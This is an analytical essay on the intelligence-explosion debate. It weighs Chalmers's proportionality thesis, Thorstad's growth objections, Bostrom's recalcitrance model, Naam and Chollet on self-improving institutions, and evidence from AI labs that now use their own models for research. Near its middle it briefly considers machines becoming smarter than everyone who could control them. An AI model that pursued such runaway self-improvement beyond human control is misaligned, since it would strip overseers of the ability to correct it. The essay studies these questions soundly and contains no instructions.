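Machines have passed the human level in mathematics and some other intellectual work, so much of the dispute now concerns Links 2 and 3, the steps to superhuman machines and then to a runaway. The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful argument for these two links in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He set it out as numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called the paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal.

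The most careful attack came from David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues that the rest of the case depends on a kind of growth that nobody has given good reason to expect.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

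1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, so he commits himself to much less about dates than Vinge did. The premises match Links 1, 2 and 3, but the argument does not include Link 4, the transformation of the world.

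Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if everything that could prevent AI++ counted as a defeater, the argument would show only that there will be AI++ unless something prevents it.

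Chalmers supported premise 1 with two arguments. The first was that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. The second was that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to do it faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. AI has since reached that level in a large part of intellectual work sooner than he expected.

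Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because making the simulation more accurate doesn't make the simulated mind more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because if a training procedure produces a machine of human-level intelligence, its makers can improve the procedure or run it for longer.

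Chalmers's account answers Max More's doubt about Link 2 better than Vinge did. More had asked why human-level machines should succeed at raising intelligence when human cognitive scientists had failed. On Chalmers's account, the machines don't have to discover how to do this, because the people who built them already have a method that works and can be extended. Roughly this has happened in mathematics, where developers kept improving the training of neural networks, and the systems went from solving school problems to answering questions that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades.

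Premise 3 adapts I. J. Good's argument, which allowed the gains to shrink with each generation so that intelligence might never pass some ceiling. Chalmers rules this out by requiring every machine to exceed its maker's intelligence by at least a fixed ratio, δ. If the first superhuman machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the people who built it, the second must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the first, and so on. After enough generations, the machines exceed any given level of intelligence.

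### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings an equally large gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. For example, a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor must be able to design a machine 10 percent better than its predecessor could.

With gains of 10 percent in every generation, intelligence doubles in about seven generations and reaches a hundred times its starting level in 49. Chalmers also describes how this could fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case the machines keep improving forever but never exceed their starting level by more than about 21 percent.

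Milder cases lie between these two. The table shows intelligence as a multiple of its starting level when the first gain is 10 percent:

| Size of each later gain | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 percent | 2.6 | 117 | none |
| 2 percent smaller than the gain before it | 2.4 | 22 | about 130 |
| 5 percent smaller than the gain before it | 2.2 | 6 | about 7 |
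| Half the gain before it | 1.2 | 1.2 | about 1.21 |

The proportionality thesis is false in the last three rows, but the second row still ends with a more than hundredfold gain. Whether diminishing returns refute the conclusion therefore depends on how quickly they diminish.

Chalmers saw that the thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose three machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on some scale, so that each is ten times as good as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2 and 3, and the gain falls from 100 percent to 50. He replied that the scale has to fit ordinary judgments about who is more intelligent. He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence", so that it needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science. Thorstad accepts this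 restatement and doesn't rely on the common complaint that nobody can define intelligence.

The journal that published Chalmers's article followed it with 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) counted about seven wholehearted sceptics among the contributors, only three of whom discussed his arguments in detail. One was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by requiring every increase to be at least δ. His answer is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would meet the requirement. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue. He wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that no commentator had focused on it.

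He also passed on a parody that a teacher had suggested to him at a talk in Berkeley. In it, a "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. The argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. The second problem need not apply to machines, because their designers can change the machine itself. But the parody shows that the form of Good's argument does not guarantee its conclusion, so a defender needs separate evidence for proportionality.

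### What Chalmers thought could stop it

Chalmers sorted the obstacles into three groups. First, there might be no self-amplifying ability, because intelligence has an upper limit close to the human level, because people are not clever enough to start the process, or because returns diminish. Second, a self-amplifying ability might have little to do with other abilities, so that machines become superb programmers but remain poor scientists. Third, the machines might be able to continue the process but not do so.

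Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of the first kind, but that obstacles of the last kind were more dangerous to the argument. Resources could run out, as they do in most natural feedback loops, though he expected energy to last for many generations of machines. He thought motives were the most likely defeaters. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might see that creating successors was not in their interest.

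When Chalmers discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not impose one for fear that a foreign power would develop the technology first, which is also Vinge's argument from competition.

### Thorstad's case against the growth

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it brings about a fundamental break in human history. He shows that this would take very fast growth, since intelligence that grew by 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Most authors therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence approaches infinity at a definite date. Thorstad thinks such growth is so unlikely at the outset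 that only strong evidence could make it credible, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

His first is that good ideas become harder to find, which Robin Hanson had also argued in 1998. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish in the shallows get caught first. He has better figures than Hanson did:

- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it led to less than one.
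- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.
- The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry put vastly more people and money into it.

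Thorstad adds that this is a feature of problems, not of the people who work on them, so handing the work to machines would not remove it.

The semiconductor figure is the most relevant, and it weakens the case for a runaway less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, the period contains between 21 and 22 doublings, so each took about 14 percent more research than the one before. Suppose that machines do the research, that the first doubling takes them a year, and that hardware twice as powerful makes them twice as productive. The second doubling requires 14 percent more work, but the machines work twice as fast, so it takes just under seven months. The third takes about four months, and the whole series takes less than two and a half years. But if doubled hardware makes the machines only 10 percent more productive, the second doubling takes twelve and a half months, and the intervals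 keep getting longer.

Rising difficulty at this rate therefore stops the acceleration only if each doubling of hardware raises the machines' research productivity by less than about 14 percent. Thorstad also argues, as a separate premise, that intelligence grows slowly with hardware.

Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck can slow a whole process. Following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, he imagines that engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest. If the process takes ten hours, the last tenth still takes an hour, so the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. For machines that improve their own hardware, the slow part might be mining, generating electricity or building chip factories.

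How much this matters depends on whether plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this question for AI research that depends on both thought and computing power. If extra thought can easily replace computing power, an explosion from better software alone looks possible. If it can't, an explosion would require conditions so favourable that a fixed number of human researchers could have started one without AI.

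Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, the chips are hard to keep cool, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. He is surely right that growth must eventually slow. But these limits apply to one technology, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence can require far less energy than present chips use. Chalmers accepted that physics sets a ceiling but saw little reason to think that evolution had recently come close to it. To refute him, a critic would need to estimate that ceiling, which Thorstad does not do.

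Thorstad's last objection is the most important, because the others depend on it. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware beneath it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly.

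This evidence has the weakness Chalmers warned about, because some of the scales are already logarithmic. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred. A linear rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a better measure. The measure that matters for a runaway is how much useful AI research a machine can do, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts show.

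### Evidence from one moment

Chalmers gave little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He thought a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a larger gain in the next generation. His example was Alan Turing, who he thought was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet who designed a computer when the average person designs nothing important.

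Thorstad objects that this evidence comes from one moment in the history of computing, whereas the conclusion follows only if the thesis holds through a long series of generations. The moment was also favourable, because when Turing worked, nobody had yet made the easy discoveries or run into a shortage of resources. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in the 1940s and still expect them to fall.

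The table above shows that this problem is serious. After ten generations, the machines in the first row have reached 2.6 times their starting level and those in the third row 2.2 times, although growth in the first row has no limit and growth in the third stops at about seven times that level.

World population is a real example. It grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, faster than exponentially for part of that time. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. When that date passed last month, the population was a little over eight billion.

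Recent mathematical models define accelerating growth and an explosion separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts growth as accelerating at a given moment if better technology is raising the growth rate at that moment. It counts growth as an explosion only if better technology keeps raising the growth rate, however advanced the technology becomes. A single observation like Chalmers's could at most show that growth is accelerating at a given moment.

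Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. It is also unclear that Turing was only slightly better than average as a designer, since what he designed suggests he was much better. Chalmers can avoid part of this objection by talking about design ability throughout, but then the example has to show that Turing's machines were better designers than he was, and they did not design anything.

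Thorstad is right that Chalmers's evidence is local, but Chalmers needs less than Thorstad implies. Chalmers wrote that the thesis need not hold for all possible machines or forever. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation gains 10 percent, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations. One example from the 1940s is still far too little evidence for that many.

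### Bostrom's optimisation power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom, who had commented on Vinge's thesis in 1998, made a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He calls the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality, optimisation power. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. The two together determine the speed of progress:

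rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Suppose a machine does most of the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, and hyperbolically if recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

Assuming that recalcitrance falls is the same as assuming the simplest case of Hanson's engineer, in which every 1 percent improvement is equally hard. A 1 percent gain is one unit at intelligence 100 and two units at 200. If both gains take the same effort, the effort per unit is half as much at 200.

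Bostrom took this assumption from Moore's law. He supposed that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months while people apply a roughly constant effort, and then added the machine's own effort. If the machine initially contributes as much as its makers do, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times the starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

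Thorstad replies that Bostrom has misread the history. Research effort was not constant, since Bloom and colleagues found that doubling hardware capacity took eighteen times as much research at the end of the period as at the beginning. Intelligence also did not double whenever hardware did. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

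The first correction doesn't support that conclusion by itself. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the last. Over the 43 years, the number of transistors added by a doubling grew about three-million-fold while the research it required grew eighteen-fold, so the research needed per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Thorstad's conclusion does follow if he is right that each doubling of hardware adds only one unit of intelligence, because the effort per unit then rose eighteen-fold. His case against Bostrom therefore depends, like his point about ideas, on how intelligence grows with hardware.

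Thorstad has a stronger reply to Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggested that the first simulated brain would be easy to speed up, that a machine could quickly learn from a store of text such as the Library of Congress, and that its owners could buy it more hardware. Thorstad finds all of these plausible but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue. A machine benefits from reading a library only once, and people already have the same books.

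AI companies have since trained models on much more text than any person could read. This produced very capable systems, as one would expect from Bostrom's suggestion, but not sudden superintelligence. Bostrom's two remaining suggestions were that a single insight into software might be enough, and that a machine might begin to improve itself quickly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad says these merely restate the hypothesis, and he is right that neither comes with evidence.

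### Answers to Thorstad

*Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, is the most direct published reply. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that makes more modest claims about growth. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version with evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth can occur.

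Their model assumes that doubling computing power roughly doubles the research that machines can do. A reader objected that copies of a single AI system lack the different background and ideas of a second human researcher. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies would start out alike but could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that hires more people from a fixed pool has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points are reasonable, since the first copies would probably contribute nearly as much as the original and the millionth much less. The assumption is therefore safer for a short burst of progress than for a long runaway.

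Economics offers a second answer. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. One reason they consider is that AI workers, unlike people, can multiply as fast as the economy can pay for them. More workers produce more output and ideas, which pay for still more workers, and this loop can accelerate even if each new idea takes more work than the last. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, similarly argued that if the price of a year's worth of AI research falls fast enough, the amount of research can grow faster than the difficulty of the problems.

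These answers show that diminishing returns are compatible with acceleration, but not that real returns are high enough to produce it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad acknowledged that such counter-models exist. But he called the weak version "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion. He said everybody had agreed until very recently that the singularity meant accelerating growth, and he accused people of using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said.

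That may be fair to some of Bostrom's followers, but it isn't true of Vinge, whose definition never required a runaway.

### How long growth must last

Thorstad says the singularity hypothesis requires growth to continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He takes this threshold from the hypothesis's advocates, including Chalmers, who compares the gap to the one between people and mice. A commenter on the forum post asked why the hypothesis needs more than a few days of explosive growth. The reply was that a short acceleration gives something like the growth of world population since 1800, which is impressive but not a break in history. The commenter answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own future, however long the growth continues after that.

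The commenter's view is much closer to Vinge's. It also weakens the comparison with population, because population growth only adds more people, while a modest increase in intelligence might make a machine smarter than everyone who could control it.

A model of growth can also be useful even if it eventually fails. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes real machines would become infinitely capable. Hyperbolic growth might describe their progress well for a short time before a plateau, but if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the start, that short time covers most of the change. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date, so a defender who gives up hyperbolic growth can still expect acceleration.

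His analysis also adds a limit that Chalmers's argument leaves out. Each cycle of the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, and growth can't become infinite by a definite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The proportionality thesis doesn't address generation time. With gains of 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, which is about four years if each lasts a month and about half a century if each lasts a year. Both meet or nearly meet Chalmers's standard of "within decades", but both are far longer than Vinge's hundred hours.

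Chalmers suggested in his reply to the commentators that speed and numbers alone could produce something close to AI++, so machines might not have to become much more intelligent. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. With 300 geniuses, that is about 47 billion times the rate of one person. He thought such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. But the example covers only the thinking. The project also had to build enormous factories to make its uranium and plutonium, and no amount of thought would have finished those in a second.

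Thorstad's objections are therefore strongest against a runaway that continues through many orders of magnitude, which Bostrom's argument requires but Chalmers's evidence does not support. They are much weaker against a burst of growth that eventually ends. If gains shrink by 5 percent from one generation to the next, growth slows throughout, as Thorstad expects, but the machines still end up seven times as capable as they began. To rule out even a sevenfold increase, a critic would have to show that gains stop near the human level, and in mathematics they have already continued past it.

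## Science and companies already improve themselves: Naam and Chollet

Thorstad and Chalmers argued mostly about machines that nobody had built, but the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam and the AI researcher François Chollet attack Link 3 with existing examples. Companies and scientific communities know more than any one person and use their own results to get better at what they do, yet none has shown runaway improvement. If these are fair examples, they are evidence against an intelligence explosion.

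### Companies as superhuman minds

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam describes companies as entities with far more than human intelligence that work on increasing it. His favourite example is Intel, which combines the brainpower of tens of thousands of people with probably millions of processor cores. Its engineers use those cores to design better processors, the same loop Hanson cited in 1998. Yet the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant, and Naam finds the progress impressive but not explosive.

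Damien Sullivan made this argument before Naam, in September 1998, during Hanson's debate on the Extropians list. He compared the market to an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts through language, writing and prices, and in which companies form, dissolve and recombine. Sullivan had heard that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and concluded that people had already created superintelligences. A few days later he added that chip designers already relied on computers, and he saw no reason why automating the rest of their work should turn exponential growth into an explosion. Vinge recalled hearing the general idea at the 1982 AI conference, where someone remarked that the gentlest version of the Singularity, in which people and machines gradually form one great organism, had happened centuries ago.

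Hanson looked for a team that had tried to create such a loop on purpose. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints his 2008 posts on the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson observed that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. As in 1998, he thought progress depends on many small insights, which for most tools come from a large community of builders and users.

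Yudkowsky partly blamed Engelbart's failure on weak "recursivity", meaning that the team's output was slow to feed back into its own work. For example, a mouse helps an engineer move around a document but doesn't make her smarter.

Intel and Engelbart show that a feedback loop need not lead to explosive growth. They are weaker evidence about superhuman machines, because a company is superhuman mainly in how much it knows and how many things it can do at once. Its engineers think no faster than anyone else, and if none of them can follow a difficult proof, the company can't either. A company therefore lacks Vinge's weak superhumanity, which means thinking faster than humans, and it is doubtful whether it has the strong kind.

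### Naam's arithmetic

Naam also gives a reason to expect the loop to fade. The difficulty of many real problems grows faster than their size. The fastest approximate methods for modelling molecules take work proportional to the square of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take four times the work. If designing intelligence scales the same way, a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 percent, and the series would level off at twice the first machine's intelligence.

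If every machine has the same amount of time and designs its successor from nothing, the machines score 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, with the human team at 1, and never pass 4. But engineers rarely start from nothing. If each machine adds its own work to all the work already done, the same N² rule gives 2, 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and the gain per generation approaches two points. The scores then have no ceiling, but there is still no takeoff, because steady gains make each doubling take longer than the last.

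Naam offers the exponent only as an analogy, and one of his examples shows how such an analogy can mislead. He listed protein folding among the problems that had stayed hard even though a dollar bought trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold accurately predicted the structures of most test proteins by learning from known structures. It didn't have to simulate every atom, which still took as much computation as before.

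The novelist William Hertling agreed with Naam that a hard takeoff was unlikely, and added that testing improvements would take time. A machine with 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each needing ten hours of training and two of checking, would take 1.4 years to test them one at a time. But he thought Naam had underestimated the effect of copying. There are perhaps a few thousand very strong human chess players, while the best chess program can run on millions of computers. If the first human-level machine needed 10,000 computers, Moore's law would reduce that to 100 in ten years and to one in twenty. The world would then contain a civilisation of such machines, many of them faster than people, without any runaway self-improvement, which Vinge would call a soft takeoff.

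Hertling's delay has mattered less than he expected, and his point about copying has mattered more. He assumed that the first such machine would fill all its makers' computers, so it could test few ideas at once. In practice, running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, so a company can run many copies as soon as training ends.

### Whether science is linear

Chollet argues that science, the best existing example of a self-improving system, progresses linearly. He also argues that a better brain alone does not make a better designer, because intelligence depends on a body, a culture and an environment. Evidence for the first claim does not automatically support the second, because science might slow down as good ideas run out even if intelligence depended only on the brain.

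*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) argues that scientific progress has not accelerated, even though science improves its own means of discovery. In the twentieth century, the number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every fifty years, their computers improved exponentially, and each discovery gave later researchers better tools. Yet nobody understood physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940, and progress in those fifty years may have been slightly less significant than in the fifty before. Chollet inferred that discoveries become exponentially harder, and that exponential growth in resources only offsets the added difficulty.

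He supported the inference with a toy model of a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort between 0 and 100 points. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and take the best combination of discoveries still available. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

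Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but an exponential that falls from 801 to 310 would reach about 120 at the next step, not 246. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, close to 801 times the square roots of 1, 2 and 3. If results grow with the square root of effort, four times the effort brings twice the results. Exponentially growing effort would then bring exponentially growing results, at half the growth rate, until the field began to run out of discoveries. So the model explains why latecomers achieve less, but it doesn't produce the straight line.

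Chollet's model of a self-improving machine has a different weakness, which is that one of its assumptions guarantees the result. Each discovery makes the next one come sooner, but the model assumes that each is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The total value can then never pass a fixed ceiling, however quickly the discoveries arrive, as in the cases of shrinking gains that Chalmers had to rule out. Chollet did allow that progress might look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, and he advised readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog.

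The observation behind the models has better support than the models do. Chollet later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who also put probabilities on Vinge's argument. For the article, they asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. Bloom and colleagues measured a fall in research productivity, which also supports the observation.

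Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", where he wrote that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought a glance at world GDP refuted the claim. He was right about the claim as Chollet worded it. But economic output differs from scientific understanding, and Yudkowsky largely agreed with Chollet about recent science. He had already written in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that science scales "ludicrously poorly" as the number of scientists grows.

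Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about the cause of the slowdown. Chollet argues that the first people in a field make the best discoveries, leaving lesser ones for those who follow. Yudkowsky mostly blames people and institutions, because scientists have to pass on ideas through speech and writing, spend years learning what others already know, and work in bureaucracies that may discard good contributions. He also considered an intermediate explanation, that important discoveries have to come one after another. If Chollet is right, machines will meet the same slowdown, whereas Yudkowsky's main explanation implies that much of it will disappear when machines do the research. If discoveries must come in sequence, adding more machines will help little, but faster ones could help a great deal.

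### Better brains and better designers

The 2017 essay was mainly about causes. Chollet argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to a body with hands and a moving head. Children who grow up without human culture never acquire language. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Today, people with extremely high IQs don't gain proportionally more power over the world. Chollet therefore compared tuning a brain without changing its surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He concluded that civilisation as a whole can build a superhuman AI, but that such an AI will be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself.

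Yudkowsky's best reply is that chimpanzees also depend on their bodies, their companions and their environment, yet humans became much more intelligent than chimpanzees. Anyone who rules out superhuman machines on these grounds has to explain why the same grounds don't rule out humans. No gifted person had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster, so their limited power is little evidence about minds that differ from ours by that much. Yudkowsky also pointed out that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. If a machine takes three days to learn to control an octopus's body, its dependence on the body hardly slows it down.

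His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days without studying any human games and surpassed what people had learned about it over thousands of years. A machine could do without human culture, at least in Go. But the program could practise in a perfect copy of its world, where the rules determined who had won. A machine testing whether a new drug works would have no such copy and no rules to settle the result.

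Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They acquired most of their abilities from text that people had written, as Chollet's emphasis on culture would suggest. But their makers could put much of that culture into a machine in a few months, which makes it less of an obstacle than he thought. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a ten-billion-dollar industry that builds environments for training AI models. For example, an expert on cross-border company buyouts designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy such environments by the thousand. This resembles the joint development of mind and environment that Chollet considered necessary, except that AI agents have begun to help build the environments too.

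Chollet has also changed his emphasis, from denying in 2017 that general intelligence exists to discussing how to reach it by 2025, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports. He argued that making models larger had reached its limits and had blurred the difference between memorised skills and real intelligence. He expected progress from systems that adapt to new problems and work out solutions for themselves, much as human programmers do. The foundation he co-founded built ARC-AGI-3 to test this kind of adaptation. The steep rise in scores during 2026 is evidence against any view that machines can't adapt to unfamiliar problems, although learning the rules of a small game is much easier than designing a better AI.

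### The brain at the centre of the loop

The main answer to both Naam and Chollet is that companies and scientific communities improve their tools and methods but not the brains that use them. Yudkowsky observed that essentially the same kind of human brain has produced all the technology in recorded history. Intel's engineers get better computers every few years, but each new engineer still takes two decades to grow up and learn, and thinks with neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second. Nobody can copy the best engineer, speed her up or rewrite the way she thinks. If she were a program, her employer could immediately copy her and speed her up, given enough computers, and could at least try to rewrite the way she thinks.

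Yudkowsky expected the least from copying. To show how badly human minds combine, he cited a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than fifty thousand people, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions. Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that this substantially weakened the evidence, but he used the match again in his reply to Chollet without mentioning the problem.

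He expected faster thinking to make more of a difference, and asked whether minds running a million times faster than human ones would still need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips.

He expected the most from better design, and computer chess shows how much that can help. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power. But people wrote both programs, so the comparison doesn't show that a machine could have found the improvement.

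Chollet's strongest objection still stands. In an interview excerpted as AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agreed that recursive self-improvement is real but said it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. Thorstad also argues this.

Yudkowsky had suggested a good test for finding a field's bottleneck, which is to look at what happens at night. Most laboratories close so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers' time is scarcer than equipment time. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, so thinking twice as fast might not speed up their research. By this test, AI research now looks more like astronomy than ordinary laboratory work, because AI companies keep their computers busy around the clock.

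Progress can still be fast despite a bottleneck. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, but the computers they used for experiments didn't speed up, progress might be only fifty times faster. That would lose 95 percent of the gain but still fit fifty years of research into one. Critics who rely on bottlenecks also need to estimate how much those bottlenecks would slow progress.

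### Teams of AI agents

A true parallel to the intelligence explosion would be a loop whose product is a better designer, as well as a better tool, and in which those designers do most of the work. It would also have to run quickly, because, as Ord shows, the time each cycle takes largely determines how explosive growth can be. No company or scientific field met these conditions when Naam and Chollet first wrote. AI companies that use their own models for research now meet some of them:

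| | Chip maker | Science | AI company using its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is a better tool for the next round | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The product is a better designer | No | No | Partly |
| The organisation can copy its best designer | No | No | Yes, if the designer is a model |
| The work can continue without people | No | No | Not yet |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff wrote their own code and documents until 2023. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they let agents write and edit whole files. Anthropic does not think it has reached full self-improvement. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic claimed in May that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company added to its software.

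Large teams of agents also share some weaknesses of human organisations. They communicate mostly in written language, so they lack the direct exchange of thoughts that Yudkowsky hoped machines would have. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and computing power a company devotes to a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated. If so, doubling the number of copies of a good researcher would produce less than twice as much useful work.

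The loop already seems to be speeding up research, whereas Intel's doublings came at a steady pace. Salvaggio reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates that Anthropic's models improved twice as fast in the past year as before, and that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. This implies that AI assistance made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic had commissioned the report, was about to sell shares to the public, and had the most useful evidence removed from the published version.

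A single doubling of the rate can't show whether the rate will keep rising, and Chollet's 2012 model allowed for a fast start. Naam now bases his doubts on whether the rise can continue, rather than on Intel. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement currently triggers only 0.1 to 0.2 further ones on average, so an improvement made by people would lead to further improvements worth 11 to 25 percent of the original before the process died out. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

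## Automated AI research as the missing mechanism

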